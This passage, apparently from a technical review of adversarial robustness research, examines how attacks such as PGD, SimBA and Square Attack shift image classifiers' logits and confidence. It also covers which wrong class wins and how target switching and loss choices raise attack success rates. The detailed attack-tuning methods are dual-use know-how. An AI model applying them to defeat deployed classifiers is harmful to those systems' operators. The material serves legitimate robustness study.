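Adversarial training changes the size of the logits as well as their directions. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The largest logit and the gap between the two largest logits were both much smaller on average in the adversarially trained networks. Both quantities were spread fairly evenly around a high average in the standard networks, whereas most values in the adversarially trained ones were small, with a long tail of large ones. In these networks, the most common gap was close to zero, and few gaps exceeded 5.

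A small gap means low confidence even before an attack. With a gap of 1 and ten classes, the confidence lies between 0.23 and 0.73, depending on the scores of the other eight classes. The standard networks often had much larger gaps, but these did not protect them. The attacks that Seguin and colleagues used reduced the standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.5% to 0%, and the adversarially trained network's from 74.0% to 41.5%. For the adversarially trained network, a large gap was a strong sign that an image would still be classified correctly after the attack. The images that an attack gets mislabelled therefore tend to be ones on which the model already had low confidence.

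Since Seguin and colleagues measured the logits of clean images, the confidence after an attack has to be calculated. Under the previous section's linear formula, adversarial training tends to reduce the wrong class's final lead, because it lowers the original margin and raises the budget needed for success. With illustrative numbers and only one serious rival:

| | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
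|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 6 | 1 |
| Confidence before the attack | 0.998 | 0.73 |
| Smallest successful budget, as a share of the budget used | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Final lead of the wrong class | 18 | 0.5 |
| Confidence after the attack | above 0.9999 | 0.62 |

The calculation overstates the standard model's final lead if its logits level off before the attacker has used the whole budget. The difference is in the same direction as in Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack on MNIST, where adversarial training lowered the average confidence in wrong labels. That average was still 81.4%, so an adversarially trained model can make errors with high confidence.

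## Does the correct-class score have to fall?

In most successful attacks, the correct class's probability has to fall, as a matter of arithmetic, but its logit doesn't. Whether the logit rises or falls depends partly on where the logits' zero point is set, which is arbitrary.

### The limit on the probability

After a successful attack, some wrong class has a higher probability than the correct class. The two can't add up to more than 1, so the correct class must end below 0.5, whatever the model or the objective. If it started at 0.867, as in the cat example, it loses at least 0.367. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki report an average confidence of 94.8% on correctly labelled MNIST digits and 54.0% on digits attacked with DeepFool. The correct class therefore averaged at most 46.0% after the attack.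 If the two averages cover similar digits, its probability fell by at least 48.8 percentage points on average.

A model with many classes can be right with a probability well below 0.5, and then the correct class can gain probability and still lose:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Adversarial class | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| All other classes together | 0.45 | 0.15 |

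An attacker who raises the cross-entropy loss on the correct label can't end at this point, because that loss would drop from 1.20 to 0.92, but one who raises the margin loss can, because the correct logit goes from leading by 0.18 to trailing by 0.12. Raising the untargeted cross-entropy loss lowers the correct class's probability by definition, so that fall in probability isn't evidence for any of the three views.

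The logit has no such limit. In one of the first toy examples, the cat logit rose by 1.5 while cat's probability fell.

### The reference level

Adding the same number to every logit of every image doesn't affect how much the logits change under attack, because the number cancels. A shift that varies with the image can affect it. For example, adding the same vector v to the weights of every class adds v · f(x) to each logit, where f(x) is the image's feature vector. This leaves the probabilities and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss unchanged for every image, so PGD takes exactly the same steps. But the attack changes the features from f(x) to f(x′), so the change in every logit differs from its old value by v · [f(x′) − f(x)].

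Suppose an attack moves the toy classifier's features from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1). The table shows how much each logit changes in three versions of the classifier: the original, one with (−2, 0) added to each class's weight vector, and one with the average of the three weight vectors, (1, 1), subtracted from each.

| Class | Original weights | (−2, 0) added | Average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |
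| Dog | 0 | +3 | +1.5 |
| Ship | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |

In the first version, the attack lowers only the correct-class score, and in the second it raises only the dog score. All three versions give identical probabilities for every possible image, so these are two descriptions of the same attack.

The last column shows the changes in centred logits, which are the logits minus their mean over all classes. Centring removes any common shift, so all three versions have the same centred logits. A common shift also doesn't affect the order of the changes, and cat has the lowest change in every column. We can therefore say that the correct class "fell the most" relative to the others without choosing a reference, such as the mean logit, but we need one to say that it "fell".

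This also affects the examples in which the correct class rises. In the earlier case of overlapping gradients, the cat logit rose by 0.043 per unit step, but after centring it falls by 0.067, while the ship logit falls by 0.093. The AdvInterp example, an image on which an attack can succeed by raising the correct class, also uses raw logits.

The correct class's centred logit can still rise when an attack succeeds. If the toy features move to (2.5, 3), the centred cat logit goes from 2 to 2.5, dog's from 0 to 3.5 and ship's from −2 to −6. This can't happen with only two classes, because their centred logits are always equal and opposite. Any change in the margin then moves both logits by the same amount in opposite directions, so it can't be attributed to just one of them.

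Some attacks also depend on the reference level. The pushes of cross-entropy, the margin loss and the difference-of-logits ratio add up to zero, so a shift shared by all the logits cancels out. The pushes of the target-logit objective add up to 1, and those of Hot/Cold added up to −6 in the example with logits of 10, 4 and 2. An attacker using either of these two objectives could change the pixels differently on two classifiers that always give the same probabilities.

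### Why training usually fixes the average

Ordinary training tends to choose the centred version by itself. With yᵢ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of class i is:

∂L/∂wᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) f(x)

The probabilities add up to 1, and so do the yᵢ, so the sum over classes is:

Σᵢ ∂L/∂wᵢ = (1 − 1) f(x) = 0

The gradients for the class weights sum to zero, and gradient descent subtracts the same multiple of each, so the sum of the class weights never changes. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) proves that this also holds with momentum, which only combines earlier gradients that also sum to zero.

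Weight decay shrinks the sum slightly at each step, and the gradients never restore what it removes. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive an exponential decay. With s for the sum of the weights, λ for the weight decay, β for the momentum and t for the total of the learning rates over all steps, it is approximately:

s(t) = s(0) · exp(−λt / (1 − β))

They tested the prediction on VGG-16 networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, and the measured sums matched it almost exactly. With momentum as high as 0.99, the sums oscillated, as their fuller equations predict. *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also derives a decay to zero for layers of this kind and finds that correcting for the finite step size makes the predicted rate much more accurate.

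The average logit of an image is the average weight vector multiplied by the image's features. Once the weight vectors sum to nearly zero, the average logit is close to zero for both clean and attacked images. Seguin and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs with momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0002. Their learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold after 100 and 150 epochs. With 45,000 training images in batches of 128, t, the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, is about 3,714. If the weight decay applied to the final layer, the sum of the weight vectors shrank to 0.06% of its starting value by the end of training. About 6% remained after 40 epochs, when they took the adversarially trained network they used in most of their comparisons.

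In such a network, raw and centred logits are nearly equal. If an attack on a ten-class model lowers the correct logit by 9, the other nine logits have to rise by about 9 in total.

### When the average can move

The argument fails for Adam and RMSprop, two popular training methods that divide each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. On its first step, Adam moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. For a single training image and ten classes, the correct class's weight for a given feature moves one way and the other nine move the opposite way. The sum of the ten weights therefore changes by eight times the step size, whereas gradient descent would not change it.

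Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the accumulated drift in language models, where the classes are the words or word fragments (tokens) the model can choose next. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the average of the output vectors was 82% as long as a typical output vector. When they gave all classes the same scaling, it was 3% as long. They attribute the drift to some words being much more common than others. The classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so the drift is probably smaller there, but nothing in Adam keeps it at zero.

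*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a drift changes neither the predictions nor the gradient passed back to earlier layers, as long as the arithmetic is exact. In the paper's language models, rounding made the drift harmful, and runs that used a 16-bit format in the last layer eventually broke down. Near 600, neighbouring numbers in that format are 4 apart, so a margin of 2 between two scores can be lost to rounding. In image classifiers that use 32-bit arithmetic, scores can drift much further before rounding matters.

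Gradient descent without weight decay is a milder exception. It leaves the sum of the weights at its random starting value, so the average logit can still move when an attack changes the features. The rule still holds with label smoothing, because its targets also add up to 1.

Xuan and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 in their main experiments with Adam. If their measurements come from that network, its raw and centred logits may have changed by different amounts. Li and colleagues found that PGD usually raised the average logit on ImageNet in pretrained networks from the PyTorch library. If the library's developers trained these networks with gradient descent and weight decay, the rise should have been tiny. Even a tiny shift can look obvious in a histogram with 20 bins, so the rise doesn't prove that hundreds of classes gained much.

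### A general fall on MNIST

Aigrain and Detyniecki trained a small convolutional network on MNIST that reached 99.65% accuracy. They used RMSprop and list no weight decay, so their training did not keep the average logit fixed. They compared the average logits of 1,000 examples of each kind of image, using only attacked digits that the network mislabelled. The average logit fell by a statistically significant amount under the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and DeepFool (p < 0.0001 for each).

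They suggest that lowering the other classes' scores is easier than raising the target's. That could explain why the correct-class score falls relative to the winning class's, but not why all the logits fall together, because lowering every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged and so doesn't help the attacker.

Average logits were also lower for images that nobody had optimised against the network, including random noise, photographs from CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing, and digits misclassified because of an added black patch. For the images that weren't digits, Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that the network doesn't detect the patterns it has learned, so its features respond weakly and the logits are low. The same mechanism could explain why logits generally fall on attacked digits, even if the attacker has no preference for lowering scores.

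A general fall exaggerates the part played by the correct class. In this invented example with ten digits, the mean logit falls by 4.4:

| Digit | Raw change | Centred change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class, from 16 to 8 | −8 | −3.6 |
| Adversarial class, from 6 to 10 | +4 | +8.4 |
| Each of the other eight | −5 | −0.6 |

The correct class falls twice as far as the adversarial class rises in raw logits, but in centred logits the adversarial class rises more than twice as far as the correct class falls. The MNIST measurements can't distinguish between these readings for real attacks, because they cover the largest, smallest and average logits but don't track the correct class's logit.

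### How far the 99.69% figure reaches

If the 99.69% figure from Xuan and colleagues means that the correct class's score fell the most, it is partly a result of counting only successful attacks, because success requires that score to fall relative to the adversarial class's. If the ten classes' score changes were otherwise in random order, the correct class would have the largest fall in 20% of successful attacks, compared with 10% of all attacks. The reported figure is far higher, so chance doesn't explain it. ImageNet would be a much harder test because, with 1,000 classes, the corresponding baseline is 0.2%.

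Counting only successes makes little difference for standard models. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Xuan and colleagues, PGD-20 reduced a standard model's accuracy from 93.85% to 0%. A model with ordinary adversarial training dropped only from 88.83% to 48.68%, so a repeat that counted only successes on that model would cover about 45% of the images it first labelled correctly. Seguin and colleagues' results suggest that these images are likely to have small margins. A small margin can reverse without a large change in the correct-class score, which makes it easier for some other class's score to fall further.

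A limited literature search found no repeat of this CIFAR-10 figure on ImageNet, vision transformers or adversarially trained models, or with other attacks, but one may exist.

Seguin and colleagues model mathematically how a small one-step attack affects the logits. In their model, the gap between the two largest logits shrinks in proportion to the squared spread of the logits around their mean, so models with large gaps lose the most. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change this result. But the prediction covers only the gap, so it is equally consistent with a fall in the correct class's logit and a rise in a rival's.

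### A measurement that would settle the question

Existing attacks are enough for a decisive experiment. The experimenter would record every logit on the clean image and after each step, subtract the mean, and calculate two numbers. The first is the rank of the correct class's change among the changes of all classes. The second is the correct class's share of the lost margin:

share = −d₁ / (dₐ − d₁)

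Here d₁ and dₐ are the changes in the centred logits of the correct and adversarial classes. The share is 50% in the three-class example above and 30% in the invented MNIST example, where raw logits would give 67%. A negative share means the correct class's centred logit rose, and a share above 100% means both centred logits fell.

The results should stay separate for each attack, model and budget, because a pooled average could come almost entirely from the easiest combination. Each comparison below changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed:

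| Factor | Conditions to compare | What a difference would support |
|---|---|---|
| Search | PGD with no, moderate and strong momentum | The greedy view, if the share falls as momentum grows |
| Objective | Cross-entropy, margin loss, difference-of-logits ratio, targeted cross-entropy | The objective view |
| Stopping point | First wrong label and end of the attack | The objective view |
| Model | Standard and adversarially trained convolutional networks and vision transformers | The geometry view |
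| Budget | 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 | None by itself; it shows whether a pattern holds for weak attacks |

The objective view already predicts that, with starting logits of 10, 4 and 2 and classes that respond equally and separately to the pixels, the share at the tie would be 51% for cross-entropy and 38% for the difference-of-logits ratio. For the geometry view, the experimenter could predict the first step from the gradients of the centred logits at the clean image. If those predictions matched the differences between models, that would directly support the geometry view.

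The data should also include unsuccessful attacks, and comparisons between models should use images with similar original margins. Otherwise, a difference between a standard and an adversarially trained model might only reflect which images the attack succeeded on. A simple check is to add the same random vector to the weights of every class and repeat the attack. For the objectives in the table, the rank and the share should stay the same, apart from rounding.

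## Which wrong class gains, and how early is it settled?

An untargeted attack can end in any wrong label, but the label is fairly predictable because it is usually a class the model already ranked high on the clean image. In gradient-based attacks that use the margin loss, the leading wrong class rarely changes during the attack. Attackers who see only the model's output scores can keep switching between wrong classes and waste much of their effort. They can largely avoid this by choosing a target class early.

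### Untargeted attacks with virtual targets

Hou and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD-20 and found that the errors were concentrated in particular classes. On a standard model, almost half of the dog images became cats (a figure caption gives "over 40%"), and over 40% of the cat images became dogs. If the errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each would have received 11% of them.

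Their explanation starts from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, in which each wrong class has a weight equal to its probability. A class whose logit is 2 higher than another's therefore gets 7.4 times the weight. A logit depends on the length of the class's weight vector and on the angle between that vector and the image's features. The lengths hardly differ (1.08 to 1.13 across the ten classes of a ResNet-18), so the angle largely determines how the classes rank. Hou and colleagues call the wrong classes at a small angle to an image's features its hard-class pairs, and conclude that these classes act as virtual targets. If a single wrong class holds all the remaining probability, the untargeted attack becomes a targeted one.

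They also developed a defence, self-paced adversarial training, which gives easily confused pairs more weight during training. With this defence, 30.6% of the attacked dog images became cats. The drop may simply reflect fewer errors overall, so it doesn't show that the errors became less predictable. PGD-20 makes a standard model mislabel nearly every image, whereas the ResNet-18 networks that Hou and colleagues trained with their method still labelled 58% to 60% of images correctly. If dogs did as well as the average image, cats would account for about three-quarters of the dog errors, a larger share than on the standard model. Dogs are usually harder to classify than average, which would lower that share.

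### The term missing from Lemma 1

Hou and colleagues state their argument as Lemma 1. With class 1 as the correct class and j running over the wrong ones, it reads:

∇ₓL = [Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ] ∇ₓf(x)

The exact gradient has one more term:

∇ₓL = [(p₁ − 1) w₁ + Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ] ∇ₓf(x)

Their appendix derives the exact version and then sets p₁ to 1, assuming an "oracle model" that labels every clean image correctly. But a correct label requires only that the correct class has the highest probability. If p₁ were 1, every other pⱼ would be 0, and the part of the formula they keep would also be 0. The omitted weight, 1 − p₁, always equals the sum of the other weights. At p₁ = 0.9999, both are 0.0001.

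The omission can reverse the predicted change in the correct class. Suppose an attacker could move the toy classifier's features directly, starting from the cat picture with logits 5, 3 and 1. Per unit step, the two formulas give:

| Formula | Direction of the features | Change in cat | Change in dog | Change in ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma 1 as printed | (0.016, 0.336) | +0.37 | +1.01 | −0.32 |
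| Exact gradient | (−0.250, 0.203) | −0.30 | +0.61 | −0.45 |

Under the printed formula, the correct class's logit rises. Xuan and colleagues cite this lemma to support their claim that the logit falls, but only the exact version supports that claim here.

The conclusion about virtual targets survives the correction. Since 1 − p₁ is the sum of the pⱼ, the exact gradient is also:

∇ₓL = [Σⱼ pⱼ (wⱼ − w₁)] ∇ₓf(x)

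Each wrong class contributes the direction that raises its logit relative to the correct class's, weighted by the wrong class's probability. The relative weights are therefore the same as in Lemma 1, and the most probable wrong class influences the step most.

### Where the errors land

Robust models show the same clustering. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) attacked 19 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, using Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). The last column below comes from their counts, which are averaged over all the models and include images that a model mislabelled even without an attack.

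| Correct class | Mislabelled images per 1,000 | Most common wrong label | Its share of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 362 | Ship | 45% |
| Car | 225 | Truck | 60% |
| Bird | 596 | Deer | 31% |
| Cat | 725 | Dog | 34% |
| Deer | 651 | Frog | 31% |
| Dog | 549 | Cat | 44% |
| Frog | 403 | Deer | 40% |
| Horse | 317 | Deer | 34% |
| Ship | 279 | Plane | 38% |
| Truck | 295 | Car | 43% |

The most common wrong label accounts for at least 31% of the errors in every class. Some of the confused pairs look alike or belong together, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that others, such as planes and ships or deer and frogs, share similar backgrounds. So "similar" here means similar to the model, which may not match human judgment. In their counts, only about 24% of all dog images were classified as cats on the average robust model, compared with the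 30.6% from Hou and colleagues, even though the attack was stronger.

On ImageNet, a model's ranking of classes on the clean image is a good predictor of its wrong label, even when the attacker used a different model. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 images that seven models all labelled correctly. They ran targeted attacks (PGD with a large budget of 38/255, and Carlini-Wagner) on one model at a time and tested the resulting images on the others. Another model gave a wrong label in 289,244 cases. In 71% of these, the label was one of the four classes that model had ranked just behind the correct one on the clean image, and in about 60% it was one of the first two. Four labels drawn at random from the 999 wrong ones would include the model's label in 0.4% of cases.

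Many of these wrong labels were close in meaning to the true ones. When the original image showed a dog or another canine, the wrong label was another canine 84.6% of the time. Canines make up 130 of the 1,000 classes, so an even spread would give 13%. For birds, which have 59 classes, the wrong label was another bird 71.4% of the time. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) reports that when weaker attacks aimed at the class least similar to the true one, some images still received a label fairly close to the truth.

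An attacker can also produce predictable errors that have little to do with the original image. *Almost for Free* (2026), a draft that still lacks some of its counts, describes an attack that applies a single optimised filter to every image. Under the stricter of two limits on image distortion, about 40% of the successful attacks on an ImageNet ResNet produced the label "window screen". Under the looser limit, the five most common labels were entirely different. The filter probably adds a texture that the model associates with particular classes.

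### How often the leading class changes

The final label doesn't show when the attack settled on it. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) recorded the leading wrong class at each step of two attacks on robust CIFAR-10 models, Auto-PGD and the paper's own Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), both with the margin loss. ACG adds a multiple of the previous search direction to each new gradient and so moves further between steps.

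| | Auto-PGD | ACG |
|---|---|---|
| Images whose leading wrong class changed at least once | 1.36% | 42.47% |
| Average number of changes per image | 0.02 | 2.14 |

With Auto-PGD, the wrong class that scored highest at the start almost always stayed highest throughout. The margin loss makes this more likely because it raises only the current leader, which tends to extend its lead. The measurement therefore doesn't show how stable the leader would be under untargeted cross-entropy, the loss in Hou and colleagues' argument.

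ACG switched between wrong classes much more often than Auto-PGD, but the two attacks usually ended with the same one. Both succeeded on 42.27% of the images, and on 94% of those they produced the same wrong label. ACG succeeded on a further 0.68% of all images, where Auto-PGD failed, and in 96.14% of these cases the wrong label was different from the class Auto-PGD had been raising. On most images, then, the wrong class that leads first is a good enough target, but on a few difficult ones a different class is better.

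One reason is that the class with the highest score may not have the nearest boundary. Carlini and Wagner define a "best case" attack, in which the attacker tries every wrong class and keeps the easiest. Trying them all is slow, so later researchers looked for a good order. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), the attacker tries the wrong classes in order of their probability on the clean image and stops at the first success. Recomputing the order on attacked images improved results only to a limited extent, which again suggests that the clean ranking contains most of the useful information.

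*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses a different order, based on this score for each candidate class j:

(zⱼ − z₁) / ‖gⱼ − g₁‖

This score is the negative of the estimated distance to the boundary with class j, using the same linear estimate as DeepFool. The attacker therefore starts with the highest-scoring classes. Suppose dog trails cat by 2 and ship trails it by 4, while the gradient differences have length 1 for dog and 4 for ship. The scores are then −2 for dog and −1 for ship, so the attacker should try ship first, although dog is the runner-up. Hou and colleagues' weights don't account for this case, because they depend only on the probabilities.

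### Class drift in attacks without gradients

An attacker without access to the model's internals has to estimate the effect of each change to the image by trying it. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, argue that such attacks suffer from class drift, in which the probability taken from the correct class spreads over many other classes and no single rival gains steadily. Queries used on a class that the attack later abandons are wasted.

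They studied three attacks of this kind:

- In SimBA, the attacker tries one small, predefined pattern at a time and keeps it if the correct class's probability falls.
- In Square Attack, the attacker changes random square patches and keeps the changes that improve the loss. The usual choice is the margin loss, but Tariolle and Yger used cross-entropy in order to isolate the effect of drift.
- In Bandits, the attacker uses queries to estimate the gradient and then follows the estimate.

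The proposed remedy is to start with an untargeted attack, see which wrong class leads after a few steps, and then switch to a targeted attack on that class. After the switch, a SimBA attacker keeps changes that raise the target class's probability, rather than changes that lower the correct class's. The target stays fixed until the attack succeeds or runs out of steps. In the main experiments, the attacker switched once the same class had led for a set number of successful steps (ten for SimBA). Switching at a fixed step worked equally well, and any point between step 5 and step 500 gave statistically indistinguishable results.

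Tariolle and Yger tested this on five standard ImageNet models, with 100 images and a max-norm budget of 8/255. For each model and attack, they compared the untargeted version, the switching version, and an "oracle" version that aimed from the start at the class the untargeted attack would eventually reach. This makes 4,500 runs. The limit was 10,000 steps for SimBA and Square Attack and 5,000 for Bandits. The success rates for two of the models were:

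| Model and attack | Untargeted | With switching | Oracle target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SimBA | 43% | 70% | 70% |
| ResNet-50, Square Attack with cross-entropy | 81% | 94% | 95% |
| ResNet-50, Bandits | 25% | 24% | 25% |
| ViT-B/16, SimBA | 46% | 52% | 51% |
| ViT-B/16, Square Attack with cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16, Bandits | 28% | 24% | 25% |

Switching raised attack success rates by far the most on ResNet-50. Over all five models, the increases were smaller, from 67% to 75% for SimBA and from 96% to 99% for Square Attack, because the attacks already succeeded often on several models.

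An attack's success depends more on which class it targets than on whether it commits to a target. On ResNet-50, aiming at a random wrong class reduced SimBA's success rate to 14% and Square Attack's to 53%, well below the untargeted versions. Aiming at the clean image's runner-up class from the first step worked almost as well as switching. SimBA succeeded 79% of the time with the runner-up and 80% with switching, while Square Attack reached 96% with both. Five steps of exploration raised Square Attack's success rate to 99%.

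These results suggest that a good target can be identified before the attack begins, and they show that untargeted SimBA often ends in a different class. On ResNet-50, the class that led when SimBA switched was always the clean runner-up. Across the models, the class chosen at the switch matched the untargeted attack's final class in only 35% to 75% of cases for SimBA and Square Attack. So in at least a quarter of cases on ResNet-50, untargeted SimBA ended in a class other than the runner-up, even though the runner-up would usually have been a good target. Tariolle and Yger don't report how often the leading class changed during the attack, so this mismatch is the most direct measure of drift in their data.

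They also compared the direction of each change to the image with that of the oracle attack, again for SimBA on ResNet-50. After 500 steps, the average cosine similarity was 0.17 for the untargeted attack and 0.87 for the switching one. Some of this difference follows from the design, because whenever the switching attack picks the oracle's class, it has the same objective as the oracle attack for most of the run and should make similar changes.

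### When switching doesn't help

Tariolle and Yger interpret switching as a substitute for the margin loss, which already raises the strongest rival at every step. They tested this with Square Attack on ResNet-50 and a limit of 15,000 steps:

| Objective | Untargeted | With switching |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% | 98.0% |
| Margin loss | 98.7% | 98.7% |

Both rows used the same search procedure. Changing only the loss closed nearly the whole gap, and switching then added nothing. This is strong evidence that the untargeted cross-entropy attack lacked information about the nearest rival class.

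Switching never helped Bandits and sometimes lowered its success rate, as on VGG-16, where it fell from 49% to 41%. Tariolle and Yger argue that estimating the gradient already gives the attack a direction. But the class chosen at the switch matched the untargeted attack's final class in only 5% to 21% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the attack moving steadily towards one class. Even the oracle target didn't improve Bandits, so choosing the class is probably not its main difficulty.

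Tariolle and Yger also found that switching made no significant difference on two adversarially trained ImageNet models, each tested with 50 images. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of images and Square Attack on 56% to 70% across all versions. On the robust ResNet-50, most images were either misclassified within 100 steps or never misclassified. Only nine or ten images were of medium difficulty, where a better direction might have helped.

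### Why gradient attacks drift less

Virtual targets (Hou and colleagues) and class drift (Tariolle and Yger) can both be real because a gradient contains more information than a change in one probability. The untargeted cross-entropy loss depends only on the correct class's probability, but its gradient gives the most weight to the wrong class with the highest probability, so an attacker who follows it moves the image mainly towards that class.

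A SimBA attacker sees all the probabilities but uses only one of them. In the cat example, two very different changes can lower it by the same amount:

| Proposed change | Logits of cat, dog and ship | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Raise dog by 0.5 | 5, 3.5, 1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| Raise ship by 1.76 | 5, 3, 2.76 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2 |

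Untargeted SimBA would accept either change, although the second does not bring the image any closer to a wrong label. An attacker using the margin loss would gain only from the first. An attacker targeting the dog class would reject the second because it lowers dog's probability.

Averaged over many random trials, the changes that lower the correct class's probability align with the gradient, so the trials provide some information about it. But each trial provides only a little, and a random change also moves the scores of the wrong classes up and down. With 1,000 classes and a limited number of queries, which wrong class scores highest can easily change.

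The claim that this difference causes the drift is an inference, unlike the gradient formula and the table, which are arithmetic. The margin-loss experiment supports it, but none of these researchers counted how often the leading class changes in a gradient attack and in a random search on the same images with the same loss. The comparison also mixes two data sets. Hou and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and Tariolle and Yger expect drift to matter less when there are fewer classes. The 1.36% figure for Auto-PGD also comes from CIFAR-10, so the leading class may change more often in gradient attacks on ImageNet than this figure suggests.

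### Spreading the errors

If the first leader is sometimes the wrong choice, a gradient attacker may benefit from considering more classes. Schwinn and colleagues designed a loss called Jitter to do this. They divide the logits by the largest absolute logit, multiply them by 10 and apply softmax. They then add random noise to the probabilities and maximise the straight-line distance between the result and the ideal output, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The noise changes the relative weights of the wrong classes at each step, so the attacker explores different directions. Adding noise to cross-entropy didn't help, which Schwinn and colleagues expected because that loss uses only the correct class's output.

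Jitter had a higher success rate than cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 19 models, with each loss run for 100 steps of Auto-PGD at a budget of 8/255. Its lead over the second-best loss ranged from 0.03 to 13.8 percentage points, with a median of about 0.5.

Not all of this gain comes from spreading the errors. On the model with the largest lead, Schwinn and colleagues added the components one at a time:

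| Loss | Images still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34% |
| Cross-entropy with rescaled logits | 18.29% |
| Straight-line distance with rescaled logits | 18.13% |
| The same with noise (Jitter) | 7.54% |

Rescaling accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement over cross-entropy, and noise for most of the rest. On another model, noise lowered accuracy by more than 3 points and produced a visibly wider range of wrong labels, while attacks with DLR never succeeded against the car and truck classes.

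Schwinn and colleagues also followed the straight line from each clean image to its attacked version on that model. The average margin changed sign 42% of the way along the line with cross-entropy and 63% of the way with Jitter, whose margin hardly changed at first. They conclude that noise helps the attacker find directions that look poor at first but succeed later. However, Jitter also shrinks the change to the image once the attack has succeeded, which moves the end of the line closer to the boundary. So the later crossing is only weak evidence that the winning class emerged later.

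Having more wrong classes take the lead during an attack doesn't always make it more successful. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) modified ACG to increase this variety. With 100 steps and the margin loss, the new version was the strongest of three attacks on 25 of 30 robust models, but it typically lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.4 points more than ACG. On ImageNet it beat ACG at every number of steps tested. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ACG typically overtook it at 400 steps or more. The extra variety seems most useful when there are many classes and few steps.

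## Does high confidence mean a strong attack?

Much of what an attack does to the logits doesn't show up in the model's confidence. The correct class can lose most of its lead while its probability stays at 1, and the logits can keep changing long after the confidence in a wrong label has reached 1. Even so, researchers often call an adversarial example strong if the model gives it a wrong label with high confidence.

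### Ten steps from 1 to 8

Wei and colleagues recorded a targeted attack that made a network label a handwritten 1 as an 8. They used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack and turned one pixel fully white at each step. The table shows the logits of three digits and the network's prediction:

| Step | Logit of 1 (correct) | Logit of 4 | Logit of 8 (target) | Predicted digit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
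| 0 | 788 | −697 | −507 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 329 | −288 | −339 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 228 | −99 | −617 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 160 | −74 | −564 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 94 | −47 | −443 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | −119 | −2 | −57 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | −148 | −34 | −11 | 8 | 0.993 |

By the eighth step, the correct class's score lead over 4 had fallen by 90%, from 1,485 to 141. The probabilities did not show this drop, because even a lead of 141 gives a probability that rounds to 1. The network then became certain that the digit was a 4, and one step later almost certain that it was an 8.

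The logits moved more gradually than the probabilities, but not evenly. The target's logit fell from −318 after the first step to −617 after the fourth, and then rose by 386 in the ninth step alone. Turning a pixel fully white is a large change, so the gradient may predict its effect poorly.

How suddenly the switch happens also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing them all by 100 would leave every label the same, but the probability of the digit 1, counting only the three digits in the table, would then fall from 1.00 at the start to 0.96 after four steps, 0.80 after eight and 0.16 after nine.

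Confidence also doesn't show whether the attack has reached its goal. The confidence of 1 at the ninth step would have meant success for an attacker who wanted any wrong label, but failure for one who wanted an 8. In Wei and colleagues' results for images of the digit 1, attacks that aimed for 8 succeeded 97% of the time and left an average entropy of 0.067 bits. Attacks that aimed for 0 succeeded only 0.1% of the time but left an average of 0.026 bits, so the network's output was more certain, on average, when the attack almost always failed.

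Wei and colleagues suggest using the logits to detect attacks. If the gaps between them narrow over several successive queries, someone may be carrying out a targeted attack, even if the predicted label hasn't changed yet.

### Three images with a confidence of 1

Saturation also hides how far logits can rise after an attack succeeds. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) altered a photograph of an arctic fox that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with a confidence of 0.99. They made three versions, and the network labelled each one "radio" with a confidence of 1. Their highest logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. On the same network, the highest logit for any natural image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23.

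They call such images over-optimised. They made them with the target-logit objective, so the logit could keep growing for as long as the attack continued.

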